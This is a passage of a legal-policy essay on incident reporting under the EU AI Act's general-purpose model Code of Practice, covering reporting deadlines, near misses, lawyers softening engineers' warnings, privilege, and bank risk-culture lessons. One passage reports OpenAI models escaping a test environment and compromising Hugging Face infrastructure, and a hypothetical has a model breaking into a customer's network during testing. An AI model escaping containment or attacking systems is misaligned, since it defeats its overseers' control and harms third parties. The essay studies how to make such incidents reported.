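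That argument reads the measure too narrowly. Anyone who suspects that the model caused the breach must also suspect that it was involved, and it would be odd if suspicion were enough for causation, which is harder to establish, but not for involvement. The recitals call for a purposive interpretation, which also favours early reports. Still, the wording leaves room for disagreement, and "reasonable likelihood" is not defined either.

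The chapter also doesn't specify whose awareness counts. Suppose the engineer forms her suspicion on 3 March, her manager passes the ticket to the incident team on 9 March, and a technical review matches the code to the model's logs on 17 March. The initial report could be due on 8, 14 or 22 March, depending on which event made the company aware. The AI Office could argue for the earliest date, since a company can only learn things through its staff. The company could reply that one employee's suspicion doesn't yet establish a reasonable likelihood. If the latest date counts, a company can delay its report by investigating slowly.

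The reporting period for high-risk systems starts earlier. The European Commission counts the days from when the provider becomes aware of the serious incident, whereas a signatory to the Code counts from when it becomes aware of its model's involvement in one. The difference is understandable, because the maker of a general-purpose model hears about cyberattacks every week and most have nothing to do with its model. But under the Code, a company could know about an attack for a month before its reporting period begins, because the start date depends on when someone connects the attack to the model.

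The European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has one field for when the provider detected the incident and another for the "awareness date of reportability". An official can compare the two dates and ask what happened in between. The nine items in Measure 9.2 include the dates of the incident but not the date on which the company became aware of its model's involvement. If the template for general-purpose models covers only those items, a company could complete it without giving the AI Office any way to tell whether the report is late.

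act legal found another omission in that template. It has no clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which one would expect in a system with three stages. The draft form for high-risk systems has one. This is easy to fix and a company can state the status itself, but a missing awareness date would matter more, because a company with something to hide would be unlikely to volunteer it.

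### Near misses

A near miss is a situation in which a serious incident could have occurred but did not. Suppose the model's safeguard failed and the model wrote working attack code, but the customer's firewall stopped the attacker. This alone doesn't require the company to report to the AI Office, and none of the four deadlines applies. But it can require the company to do quite a lot of other work.

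Under Measure 1.3, a signatory must assess its Framework early if it has reasonable grounds to believe that it isn't following the Framework or that the Framework is no longer adequate. Examples of such grounds include near misses likely to indicate an unacceptable systemic risk. These can involve the signatory's own model or a similar one, so a competitor's near miss may count. If the assessment leads to a change in the Framework, the signatory sends the AI Office the new version and an explanation of the change. If the Framework stays the same, the chapter doesn't expressly require the signatory to send the Office the assessment.

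Measure 7.6 could affect the company sooner. Each Model Report justifies why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. If the company has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification, it must update the report. The examples of such grounds again include near misses. The update requires a full new risk assessment, although the company can reuse the parts that still hold. It also requires a changelog explaining how and why the report changed, and the AI Office gets access within five business days of the company approving the update. The Office could therefore learn from a changelog about the attack that the firewall stopped, even though nobody reported it as an incident.

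Near misses can also appear in a later incident report. If the same safeguard had failed five times before an attacker got through, and the company's monitoring had detected those failures, the pattern belongs in the final report under the ninth item.

Suppose the engineer writes, "Safeguard failed again, the customer's firewall saved us." Her note has no automatic legal effect, since one small failure may not undermine a justification that already allowed for some failures. But it could give the company "reasonable grounds" that require a new assessment, and if a serious incident follows, it shows that the company knew about the failure. A cautious lawyer might prefer her to call it a bug. Her choice of word shouldn't affect the duty to update, which depends on what the company has grounds to believe, but someone searching for near misses won't find a ticket that calls the failure a bug.

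Companies also have good reason to keep such notes, because Measure 2.1 requires signatories to consider near misses when they identify systemic risks, and the safety team can't do that if nobody records them. This is hard because the definition of a near miss has no lower limit, and at a company with many millions of users almost any safeguard failure could have led to something serious. Each company has to decide for itself which failures count as near misses, so two signatories with equally safe models might record very different numbers.

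### A definition written for AI systems

The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 leaves out the Article 55 duty, but it includes two short paragraphs on general-purpose models near the end. There the Commission notes that Article 3(49) defines a serious incident "only in relation to AI systems". It refers model providers to Commitment 9 and to its separate guidelines on general-purpose models.

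Under Commitment 9, the test is whether the model's involvement led to the harm. It doesn't matter whether the model was running in its maker's own chatbot or in another company's product.

The Commission's observation may also help clarify how to treat cybersecurity breaches, which only the Code mentions. If the Act defines serious incidents only for AI systems, then arguably it has no definition for models to override the Code's, and the five-day deadline can apply to a serious breach even if nobody was hurt. This is an inference from one sentence in a draft, but it is a better argument for reporting such breaches than the Code's wording alone.

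The rest of the guidance can help by analogy. The law firm Latham & Watkins advises companies subject to both regimes to align their reporting processes where possible. Three of the Commission's interpretations would matter to the engineer:

- **Causation.** An incident causes a harm if the harm would not have occurred in its concrete form without it, or probably would not have. Indirect causes count, as when a system misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment. If the model wrote the code that got the attacker in, it would probably meet this test. If it only corrected the spelling in a phishing email, it probably wouldn't.
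- **Misuse.** Causation extends to reasonably foreseeable misuse of a system. Criminals' use of a capable coding model to write attack code is surely foreseeable by now.
- **Fundamental rights.** Only infringements that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale" should be reportable. The theft of a few dozen customer records would therefore probably fall short, while the theft of millions might not.

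Where the facts are unclear, the Commission favours reporting. A provider that doesn't yet know whether damage to critical infrastructure is irreversible should still send an initial report within two days. A signatory that waited for certainty about a similar disruption would struggle to defend the delay, because the Code also allows gaps in the initial report.

In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the European Commission asked for feedback and examples on how the duty to report interacts with other reporting regimes. No final version of the guidance appears to have followed by October 2026, and the postponement of the main high-risk obligations may have made finishing it less urgent. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* pointed out that in September 2026 it was still unclear how severe an incident must be before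 a provider has to report it.

### Harm during testing and internal use

The Code's wording suggests that it would count as a reportable incident if the company's own model, with no outside attacker, broke into the customer's network during a test. Signatories commit to reporting incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which according to the recitals includes development before a model reaches the market. The glossary defines "use" of a model to include use by the signatory itself.

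The Act is less clear on whether it covers models that a company uses only internally, a question that *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) examines. Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to providers that *place* general-purpose models on the EU market. The main argument against covering internal models is Recital 97, under which the obligations should apply once a model is on the market. The recital also excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model any unreleased model used only for research, development and prototyping.

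The paper then gives two ways the Act might still apply. Building a model into an AI system that the company uses internally might count as placing the model on the market. Or "placing on the market" could include making a model available for business use in the EU, even if the provider is the only business using it. The second reading stretches the ordinary meaning of the words, since people don't usually say they've put something on the market when they keep it for themselves.

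Whether the incident must be reported therefore depends largely on which model was involved. If the model was already on the market, its provider is subject to Article 55, and there is little reason to exempt an incident because it happened in a test. The Act's rule for high-risk systems, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, also depends on whether a provider has placed the system on the market. If the model was an unreleased prototype used only for research, Recital 97 is a serious obstacle to requiring a report. An unreleased model that already writes much of the company's everyday software falls somewhere in between, because research is no longer its sole purpose.

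In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about hacking incidents involving their models before the public knew of them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. This doesn't settle whether the law required them to report, since a company can brief a regulator without accepting that it had to.

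A signatory could still be breaking its commitment under the Code if it didn't report an incident with a prototype. But if the Act doesn't cover the prototype, the company faces little legal risk for not reporting, since a breach of the Code alone carries no fine. The engineer may not know whether the Act applies, because the logs could come from a version that the company plans to release the following month.

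## The view that the reporting duty will lead lawyers to filter warnings

A company that can be fined for failing to report what it knows has a reason to know less, or at least to keep less of it in writing. One can reconstruct this argument from the Code's wording and what lawyers do after data breaches.

The argument starts with the awareness trigger, under which a reasonable suspicion can be enough to start a signatory's deadlines. If only one engineer suspects something and she hasn't written it down, an outsider will struggle to show that the company suspected it, but a dated ticket makes this easy to show. The ticket therefore affects what the AI Office could later prove, including whether the company was negligent, even though it doesn't change what happened to the customer.

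### How a warning shrinks on its way to counsel

Suppose the engineer drafts this ticket on a Wednesday afternoon:

> Our model wrote part of the code that hit the customer. The cyber safeguard didn't trigger. I flagged this gap in January.

She hesitates before posting it. She isn't certain about the first sentence, so she could spend two more days comparing code samples. She could also change "wrote" to "may have helped write", or tell her manager in person instead. She would be tempted to do these things at any company, even without an AI Act, because she might be wrong and might embarrass the colleague who built the safeguard.

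Her manager has more to lose, since his team did nothing about the gap in January. He can ask her to reproduce the result before she files anything, which seems like good engineering practice but takes a week. He can also file the ticket himself as "possible model-assisted activity at a customer, investigating", which leaves out both the safeguard and his team's inaction in January. Or he can put it in the ordinary bug tracker, which the people counting near misses won't check.

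The reporting duty matters most once the warning reaches counsel. A careful lawyer will notice that the ticket might start a five-day reporting period, that the sentence about January suggests negligence, and that the warning rests on one person's reading of some logs. So she asks the team to stop writing and join a call, and she hires an outside security firm that reports only to her. Until that firm finishes, she takes the view that the company doesn't yet suspect its model's involvement "with reasonable likelihood". The company now records the matter as a "customer security event, origin under review".

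Competent lawyers do all of this, and her view of the reporting period is arguable. But three weeks later, the team that maintains the safeguard receives a request to "review logging around cyber controls". They don't learn that the safeguard failed or that an attacker has already exploited the gap, so they put the request behind their other work. The gap stays open, which is a bigger problem than the deadline the company may also have missed.

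### The employee's risk and the company's exposure

An engineer who gives a warning can get a bad performance review, gain a reputation for being difficult or lose her job. The warning can also hurt the company, because a regulator or a court may later ask why the company didn't act on it.

The risk-culture clauses mostly address the risk an engineer takes by raising a concern. If her company runs anonymous surveys, welcomes challenge and never retaliates, she can post her ticket without fear. But the company's lawyers would have the same incentives as before, and could treat her well while still asking her to phone next time instead of writing. The main exception among the clauses is the line in Measure 8.2 on access to information.

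Making it safer for engineers to raise concerns may even increase the risk to the company. Staff who feel safe will send more warnings, some of which will be alarming, badly worded or wrong. Each warning is a document that the company's lawyers may one day have to explain, so good reporting channels give them more to filter.

The two problems affect each other. An engineer whose three-sentence warning is reduced to "origin under review" will probably conclude that the company didn't want to hear from her, regardless of the survey results. Over time, filtering by lawyers may produce the silence that the risk-culture clauses are supposed to prevent.

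### An illustrative calculation

The numbers below are invented, and the fines are much smaller than the maximum for a large company. A company suspects that its model was involved in a breach, decides that the suspicion is too weak to report, and must choose whether to raise the problem internally in a written ticket or by phone. If the incident later turns out to have been reportable, the ticket makes the fine larger because it proves that the company had a warning. The ticket also makes it more likely that someone fixes the safeguard before another attacker finds the gap.

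| | Written ticket | Phone call only |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the Commission later fines the company | 2% | 2% |
| Fine in that case | EUR 60 million | EUR 20 million |
| **Expected fine** | **EUR 1.2 million** | **EUR 0.4 million** |
| Chance that the safeguard stays broken | 20% | 40% |
| Chance that a broken safeguard leads to another incident | 5% | 5% |
| Cost of that incident to the company | EUR 50 million | EUR 50 million |
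| **Expected cost of another incident** | **EUR 0.5 million** | **EUR 1.0 million** |
| **Total expected cost to the company** | **EUR 1.7 million** | **EUR 1.4 million** |

The ticket adds EUR 0.8 million in expected fines and saves EUR 0.5 million through learning, so the phone call is cheaper by EUR 0.3 million. The table does not include how the company treats the engineer.

If another incident would also cost customers and the public EUR 450 million, the phone call adds EUR 4.5 million in expected harm to them (an extra 20% chance of a broken safeguard, times 5%, times EUR 450 million). That is fifteen times the EUR 0.3 million the company saves.

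The result depends on the assumptions. If another incident would cost the company EUR 80 million, the two options cost the same, and if it would cost more, the ticket is cheaper. A company whose business depends on customers trusting its model might well lose more than that. It could also avoid the larger fine by reporting its suspicion at once, though it would then face some awkward questions from the AI Office.

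But the person who makes the choice may not weigh every outcome in the table. A legal department is responsible for fines and lawsuits, while other parts of the company benefit when a fixed safeguard prevents an incident. A lawyer who considers only the expected fine will prefer the phone call even when the ticket is better for the company.

### What lawyers do after data breaches

The closest evidence comes from cybersecurity. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, studied how lawyers' efforts to keep breach investigations confidential affect what companies learn from those investigations. Between 2020 and 2022, they conducted 69 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes with lawyers, insurers, regulators and forensic investigators (specialists who work out how an attacker got in). They recruited many participants through insurers' lists of pre-approved law firms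 and security firms. After the interviews, they sent all participants a summary of the findings and asked for corrections.

Outside lawyers run many of these investigations in the United States. CrowdStrike, a large security company, reported that outside counsel directed 49% of its investigations in 2020. Companies choose this mainly for legal privilege, the right to withhold confidential communications with a lawyer from courts or authorities. American litigants can force a company to hand over its internal documents, and a company has a better chance of withholding an investigator's findings if its lawyer hired the investigator.

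None of the 23 lawyers asked about this always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half had a standard practice of telling them not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups". Many lawyers had become more cautious after 2020, when a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an investigator's report. One of them had obtained written reports about 75% of the time before that ruling, but went without one in at least 75% of cases afterwards.

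The interviews also contain close parallels to what happened to the engineer's ticket:

- **Softening.** Virtually every lawyer said that lawyers and investigators drafted any report together. One lawyer's guidelines were "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who didn't want a report to say that a particular server was vulnerable.
- **Keeping advice oral.** Investigators might arrive with nine ideas for improving security, and the lawyer would ask them to leave all nine out of the report. If the client adopted only three and another attack followed, the list would show what it had neglected.
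- **Narrowing the audience.** Most lawyers restricted high-level discussions to a few decision-makers. The employees who knew the systems best often had to leave a call once they had answered the questions put to them.

Investigators said this made it harder for companies to learn. IT staff couldn't point to a written recommendation when they asked for money, and nobody could check a year later whether the company had followed the advice. Lawyers who relayed technical findings often got them wrong.

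The worst cases were also the least likely to be written up. Lawyers were more willing to commission a report when the client had strong security and had simply been unlucky. One said that some findings are "just so bad that you don't want to reduce that to writing". If AI companies behaved the same way, their own safety teams would be relying on written records that made the companies' safeguards look better than they are.

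*Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper drawing on the same interviews, reports that some lawyers suggest edits that obscure the root cause of a breach and the measures that could have prevented it. Similar edits to incident reports under the Code would threaten the root cause analysis that Measure 9.2 requires signatories to report.

Regulators often received little. One law firm never gave them documents and offered to answer their questions orally. One regulator rarely obtained reports and had mostly stopped asking for them, because by then most companies weren't writing any. Another lawyer explained that data-protection and health-privacy rules often require a company to document what it found, and that their firm wrote a separate report for that purpose. This example is the closest to the position of a signatory under Article 55(1)(c), who could likewise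 give the AI Office a correct but thin document while counsel keeps the useful one.

Schwarcz and colleagues' sample contained no AI companies, and they did not interview companies' own general counsel. They also acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common a practice is or what causes it. The lawyers they interviewed mainly feared lawsuits, whereas a signatory also has to worry about missing a regulator's deadline. The study is good evidence that lawyers limit documentation when it creates legal risk, but it doesn't show that a duty to report incidents makes them do so. Schwarcz and colleagues want more mandatory disclosure after breaches, combined with stronger confidentiality for the investigation.

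The insurance business also explains some of the findings. The lawyers most opposed to written reports tended to work at firms that handle many breaches referred by insurers and follow much the same protocol each time. Lawyers at large, expensive firms, which Google or OpenAI would presumably hire, were more likely to decide case by case.

The interviews also suggest that filtering may do less damage before an incident than after one. Several lawyers said they toned down security assessments that showed glaring weaknesses. But most participants doubted that companies were giving up preventive testing because of the documents it creates, since the benefits of finding weaknesses early far outweigh the legal risk. Signatories may therefore keep testing their models thoroughly even if their accounts of real incidents become shorter.

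### Privilege in the United States and before the Commission

The benefit to a company of sending a warning through its lawyers depends partly on who later asks for the documents. In the United States, privilege can cover advice from both in-house and outside lawyers. It can also cover consultants that lawyers hire to help them give legal advice, and a related rule protects material that lawyers and their consultants prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Courts look at who hired the investigators, who paid them and how widely the company shared their findings. This explains some odd practices that Schwarcz and colleagues describe, such as hiring a security firm that doesn't know the client's network, or paying the firm from the legal budget.

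The rule in Commission investigations is narrower. The leading judgment is the European Court of Justice's *Akzo v. European Commission* (2010), case C-550/07 P. In February 2003, Commission officials searched offices in Manchester for evidence of anti-competitive practices. They copied two emails between the general manager of Akcros Chemicals and an in-house lawyer at Akzo Nobel. The lawyer belonged to the Dutch bar, and his employment contract required the company to respect his independence. The companies argued that privilege covered the emails.

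The Court disagreed. Under EU law, privilege applies only if a communication is connected to the client's rights of defence and comes from an independent lawyer, meaning one the client doesn't employ. The Court reasoned that in-house lawyers depend economically on their employer and can't ignore its commercial strategy, even if professional rules bind them. This lawyer also coordinated the company's competition law work, which tied him even more closely to his employer.

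If the same rule applies under the AI Act, the engineer's email to the general counsel asking whether to open a ticket would have no protection from the Commission. Sending it to outside counsel instead might not protect it either. In *Akzo*, the Commission argued that the emails were unrelated to the rights of defence, because one merely asked for comments on a draft letter and the other contained changes to the wording. The Court never had to decide that point, but the Commission could raise the same objection to an email about how to phrase a ticket.

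*Akzo* was a competition case, so applying it to the AI Act requires an inference. Some of the Court's reasoning is general. It described the rights of the defence as fundamental "in all proceedings in which sanctions" may be imposed, which would include proceedings for a fine under Article 101. It also refused to let national law define privilege where an EU institution had acted under an EU regulation that didn't refer to national law. But the Court explained the need for uniform rules by referring to inspections in "anti-trust proceedings", and a company could argue that the judgment applies only to those proceedings.

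Commentators read the ruling broadly when it came out. An article on the legal news site Mondaq took it to apply to any proceedings involving enforcement by EU institutions, and Jones Day's *Antitrust Alert* (2010) took it to cover EU investigations and proceedings, "including antitrust". The broad reading seems better, because the Court's doubts about in-house lawyers concern their employment, which is the same whether the Commission is investigating a cartel or an AI model. Still, the Court accepted that privilege may differ between Commission and national investigations, so a national authority might have to respect the confidentiality of an email that the Commission could read.

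*Akzo* makes a company's own legal department a poor place to hide a warning from the Commission, but it also gives the company a reason to use outside lawyers earlier, or to stop putting warnings in writing, because a phone call leaves no document to seize. American signatories also have to consider lawsuits at home. Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers often withheld documents from regulators because disclosure might waive privilege in later lawsuits. A Californian company could therefore trust the AI Office with its full analysis and still withhold it because a plaintiff in California might use it against the company.

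Privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts. If the safeguard failed and a reportable incident followed, the signatory has to report the failure even if it first learned the details from its lawyers.

### How persuasive the argument is

The calculation above assumed, optimistically, that nobody finds out about the phone call. The engineer will remember it, her colleagues may have discussed it in a chat, and the customer will probably have hired its own investigators. Suppose the fine would be EUR 200 million if the Commission learned that the company had received a warning and deliberately kept no record. With the other numbers unchanged, the ticket becomes the cheaper choice once the chance of discovery during an investigation exceeds about 8%. These figures are only illustrative, but a modest chance of exposure could remove the incentive if the penalty for concealment is much higher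 than the penalty for an honest mistake.

One lawyer who asks for written recommendations told Schwarcz and colleagues that a judge would see their absence as a "transparent effort to hide information". A company that gives the AI Office misleading answers also risks a separate fine. But that threat does more to stop companies from altering or hiding documents than to make them create documents in the first place. Another lawyer said that when opponents demand a report, it is easier to say "we don't have one". The duty to document serious incidents would make that answer dangerous after a clearly serious incident. It gives much less protection to a record of a mere suspicion, which is what the engineer is thinking of writing.

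A regulator's own conduct also affects how willing companies are to cooperate with it. Some lawyers commissioned reports because their clients were heavily regulated and wanted to show that they had responded well. One always complied with requests from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, because the client would have to deal with it again. Many saw little point in cooperating with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, which they thought either lacked the staff to bring a case or punished companies however much they cooperated. Signatories will deal with the AI Office every time they release a major model, so they have good reason to maintain a working relationship with it. They will have less reason to be candid if the Office treats an early, uncertain report as an admission of guilt.

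Lawyers are sometimes right to intervene. After one breach, a chief executive saw that someone had compromised the IT director's computer and concluded that the attackers had got in through it. The timestamps later showed that the breach had begun before that computer was compromised. The engineer could be making a similar mistake, since code that looks like the model's work may have come from a competitor's model or from a person. A lawyer who asks how she knows may stop the company from sending the AI Office a false report.

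However, that justifies checking the report before it leaves the company, not keeping the original from the people who maintain the safeguard. They are better placed than any lawyer to find out whether she is right. A company could give them her three sentences on Wednesday afternoon, marked as unconfirmed, while counsel works on the version for the AI Office. The drawback is that her version would then exist, and the Commission could ask for it.

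## The view that the Code's provisions can keep staff reporting

The best reason to think that the Code can counteract legal filtering is that a company whose engineers routinely log every suspected safeguard failure has few occasions to ask a lawyer whether to log one. This argument is a reconstruction from provisions with broader purposes. The recitals and the commitments on responsibility and incidents don't mention lawyers who soften or hold back warnings.

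### Writing things down before anyone knows they matter

The argument starts from recital (j) of the Safety and Security chapter, in which signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Samwald and colleagues add that recording processes need to be in place beforehand.

Such a process would change the engineer's position. On Wednesday afternoon neither she nor the company's lawyers can know whether the break-in will prove to be a serious incident. If staff have to log every suspected safeguard failure anyway, her ticket is one of hundreds, most of which lead to nothing serious, and a missing ticket would look odd. A lawyer who told her to phone instead would be advising her to bypass a process the company had promised to have. The breach lawyers in the American interview study mostly shaped reports they had commissioned themselves, and they would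 find it harder to take over a log that already existed when they arrived.

The weakness is that each company designs its own process. Recital (j) doesn't specify what staff should log or when, so a company could adopt a process that starts with calling a lawyer.

The sentence about wrongdoing helps less than it seems to. A report that a safeguard failed is evidence of the failure, even if it isn't an admission of wrongdoing. The recital records what signatories recognise, so it can't bind a Californian court. It doesn't strictly bind the Commission either, although the Commission would undermine a code it has endorsed if it treated prompt reports as confessions. The sentence also covers the report to the AI Office, not the ticket the engineer is worried about.

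Still, a modest change in how regulators treat records could matter. In the previous section's invented calculation, the phone call was cheaper than the ticket because the ticket raised the possible fine to EUR 60 million. The ticket would be cheaper if that fine were below EUR 45 million. The AI Office could lower the fine for companies that recorded a problem early, even when the record is embarrassing.

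### Following the engineer's warning through the company

The engineer's warning could lose its content at five points, and the Code has something to offer at each of them:

| Step | Provisions that might help | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer decides whether to write | Recording processes; surveys that could reveal fear | No clear duty to write down a mere suspicion, and no leniency if the mistake was hers |
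| Her manager rewords or misfiles the ticket | A risk executive outside product and research | No stated right to go around the manager |
| Counsel takes over | Risk staff's access to information; records of key decisions | No limit on what lawyers may ask staff to change |
| The safeguard team receives a vague request | A duty to investigate causes and use the results in risk assessment | No requirement to pass on the original warning |
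| The company reports to the AI Office | The required contents of the report | No history of internal warnings |

The risk executive is probably the most useful of these. If the engineer's manager files her finding as "possible model-assisted activity", she can take it to someone whose launch isn't at stake. That executive is also responsible for conducting risk assessments. A safeguard that failed in a real attack changes those assessments, so the executive has a professional reason to want her three blunt sentences rather than the edited version. But a company could appoint a risk executive who only sees monthly summaries, and an engineer who has never heard of the role won't write to the person who holds it.

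Whoever provides assurance to the board could also find the problem. An internal auditor might notice that a team of 80 engineers has filed no reports in a year. She could also compare the first and last versions of twenty randomly chosen tickets, which would reveal legal filtering more directly than anything else in the Code. Commitment 8 doesn't require these checks, however, and an auditor who only confirms that a reporting channel exists could also claim to have given the board some assurance.

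Under Measure 10.1, the AI Office can request records of a company's risk processes and key decisions, which makes it harder for the company to explain later why nothing was reported. A standing instruction to phone counsel before opening any ticket is arguably such a process, so the company would have to disclose it or risk being caught omitting it. A manager's one-off "call me first" is probably not a key decision. The company may also compile these records after the Office asks for them, which gives its lawyers another chance to choose the wording.

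The same measure requires the company to keep a detailed, up-to-date description of the model's safety mitigations for at least ten years after placing the model on the market. If the safeguard team quietly repairs the gap in April, the description should change that month. An official can compare the two versions and ask what prompted the repair. A lawyer who is careful about tickets may overlook this record because it is outside the incident file.

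The case for this view is stronger once an incident is clearly serious. Under Measure 9.2, signatories will investigate its causes and effects "with a view to informing systemic risk assessment". The Code also requires them to consider incident information continuously and adjust their safeguards in response. A company can't easily do that if only its outside counsel has a good account of the failure. A lawyer may still run the investigation, but the people who assess and reduce risk need its results. These provisions don't help when the company has closed a suspicion as "origin under review", because it then has no serious incident to investigate.

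Anonymous surveys could reveal what the records miss. A question such as "Has anyone asked you to discuss a safety concern by phone instead of in writing?" would be easy to include, and staff would be unlikely to give a misleading answer by accident. But the Code lets the company choose the questions, and a general question about comfort wouldn't reveal such requests, because an engineer may be perfectly comfortable raising concerns by phone.

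The Code helps least when staff raise concerns by phone. If a manager asks an employee to call before she writes anything, and she does, the auditor has no ticket to sample and the risk executive has no document to request. Only she and her manager know about the warning until someone asks her about it.

### How close Measure 8.3 is to bank supervision

Much of this depends on whether an outsider can require a healthy culture and then check that a company has one. Bank supervisors have tried to do both for more than a decade. In its *Guidance on Supervisory Interaction with Financial Institutions on Risk Culture* (2014), the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, calls weaknesses in risk culture a root cause of the global financial crisis. It groups the signs of a sound culture under tone from the top, accountability, communication and challenge,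 and incentives.

The more detailed indicators in the draft, the Financial Stability Board's *Guidance on Supervisory Interaction with Financial Institutions on Risk Culture* (2013), resemble the seven examples in Measure 8.3:

| Measure 8.3 of the Code | The Financial Stability Board's 2013 draft |
|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by communicating the Framework | Leaders' behaviour must reflect the values they state, and they monitor how quickly managers address issues |
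| Staff can challenge decisions | Managers encourage other views and regularly assess how open each layer is to dissent |
| Incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, and risk staff are independent | Pay and promotion reflect risk behaviour, and the chief risk officer has direct access to the board |
| Surveys find that staff are comfortable and know the channels | Systematic assessments of whether staff know how to escalate and believe that dissent is welcome |
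| Staff use the channels and the company acts on reports | Staff can raise discomfort without alleging wrongdoing, and the bank acts on it |
| A whistleblower policy and no retaliation | Leaders encourage whistleblowing, and the bank follows its stated policy in practice |

The European Banking Authority's guidelines contain similar provisions. *Risk culture*, a page from Belgium's central bank, refers to the 2021 version and lists tone at the top, diversity and inclusion, accountability, communication, challenge and the absence of incentives to take risks. All but diversity and inclusion have some counterpart in Commitment 8.

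Samwald and colleagues name neither body in the recitals or in Commitment 8, but their vocabulary suggests an influence. Measure 8.1 assigns oversight to a committee of "the management body in its supervisory function", such as a risk or audit committee. The European Banking Authority uses the same phrase for the same two committees in its *Consultation Paper on draft amended Guidelines on internal governance* (2025). The drafters may have taken it from banking rules or from another text on corporate governance.

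The Code is weaker than the banking draft in ways that matter for filtering. The Financial Stability Board wanted clear consequences for people who ignore escalation procedures, so a bank manager who held back a warning could be penalized. Measure 8.3 has no equivalent, and the engineer's manager risks little by waiting a week. Under the banking draft, supervisors should also consider the indicators collectively, whereas the Code joins its indicators with "and/or".

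The biggest difference is who checks a company's culture. The Financial Stability Board relies on supervisors who already have access to information and people across a bank, and who gather evidence on culture through their other work. It wanted to avoid culture being "managed as a compliance-driven exercise". The AI Office, by contrast, will mostly see what companies send it or what it knows to ask for. The banking guidance also includes legal departments among the control functions that should have more influence over culture, so it is unlikely to reassure people who think lawyers are the problem.

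### What happened when a bank told its staff to speak up

Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest financial institution, ran a campaign called SpeakUP from 2014 to encourage staff to raise problems. In August 2017, after a series of scandals and a lawsuit over money-laundering controls, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) set up an inquiry into the bank's governance and culture. Laker, Broadbent and Samuel reported the results in *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (2018).

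The inquiry's evidence was unusually rich. It sent a 61-question survey to nearly 10,000 staff, from top executives down to people who report to a manager, and about 6,000 answered. It also held focus groups with around 110 randomly chosen managers, interviewed over 90 directors and staff, and reviewed more than 10,000 documents.

The bank's internal auditors counted a 24% rise in identified risk issues during 2016 and attributed it mainly to business staff finding and logging more of them. Laker and colleagues thought the campaign and the chief executive's emphasis on raising issues had probably caused this. Managers in the focus groups said they felt safe speaking up.

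This is encouraging for the drafters, but it doesn't directly test a culture requirement. The bank ran SpeakUP by its own choice, not because a regulator demanded it, and the inquiry had no similar bank without a campaign for comparison. Some of the rise may also reflect repetition, because interviewees said staff were logging many symptoms of the same few underlying problems.

The inquiry asked staff whether they were confident of being protected if they reported misconduct or other risk issues through a confidential channel. About 95% of executive general managers agreed, compared with 68% of middle managers. The other 32% of middle managers may not all have been afraid, since they could answer "neutral". But they were unconvinced even though the bank had a public whistleblower policy that covered former staff, and had followed it in every individual case the inquiry reviewed.

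The bigger failure came after staff had raised concerns. Over the three years to June 2017, the average time the bank took to resolve its most serious issues rose from 200 to 275 days. In the first half of 2016, business units closed 12% of audit issues without fully dealing with the risk, although this fell to 8% in the second half. In one case, managers knew about weak controls in December 2011 but started a project to fix them only after APRA intervened. They ended that project in January 2015 despite an auditor's doubts, and resumed it after a damning audit that October. The bank confirmed that it had closed the issue in March 2018.

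Staff described a kind of learned helplessness. They had got used to raising issues without expecting anyone to resolve them, and the volume of entries in the risk system had become "overwhelming". The engineer's warning could be lost this way too, if her three sentences were recorded word for word in a system that everyone is encouraged to use but then went unaddressed for 275 days.

The bank already had several of the structures that the Code relies on. It had a chief risk officer, but the risk function's influence was uneven, and more than half of the executives interviewed had seen or experienced difficulty in getting the business to act on risk decisions. Internal audit found many of the most serious problems and reported them to the board's audit committee, which didn't follow up systematically. The executive committee's charter required members to challenge one another, but Laker and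 colleagues called the encouragement to do so "more nominal than real", since people who were challenged often became defensive.

Outside pressure had more effect. After an APRA review in December 2015, the board began to receive regular reports on long-unresolved issues. This supports the drafters in one respect, because it suggests that a regulator can change what a board sees by asking the right question.

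The inquiry is only indirect evidence about legal filtering. Laker and colleagues blamed the unresolved issues on complacency, weak oversight and poor follow-through, and did not accuse lawyers of rewriting them. But they described the bank's dealings with regulators as slow, legalistic and at times dismissive. When APRA concluded in 2015 that the bank wasn't effectively identifying, escalating and addressing significant operational risks, the bank accepted several specific failings but disputed the overall conclusion. Staff were logging more and more problems internally while the bank stayed defensive towards its supervisor. Encouraging employees to speak up therefore doesn't necessarily make a company more candid with its regulator.

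### Good indicators in an unhealthy culture

The obvious objection to Measure 8.3 is that a company can satisfy its indicators without having a healthy risk culture. Commonwealth Bank would have done fairly well on them in 2017, yet the inquiry found widespread complacency "from the top down". The bank's chief executive had promoted speaking up, its staff used the reporting system more every year, and its whistleblower policy was public. Over 90% of survey respondents said the bank had clearly communicated their risk responsibilities, and internal audits of risk culture consistently found high awareness.

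The bank would have failed the part of the fifth indicator that requires a company to act appropriately on reports, which is a point in favour of the drafters' list. But the failure became visible because somebody had recorded how long issues stayed open and which ones staff had closed too early. The final Code doesn't ask signatories for such figures on internal warnings, and it dropped the second draft's suggestion to keep records of response times.

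Staff may answer a survey differently depending on who runs it, and the Code lets the company run its own. The inquiry's survey found that staff often became defensive when colleagues challenged their views, and on this question its results contrasted most starkly with those of the bank's own survey. This suggests that employees had been giving the bank more reassuring answers than they gave the regulator's inquiry.

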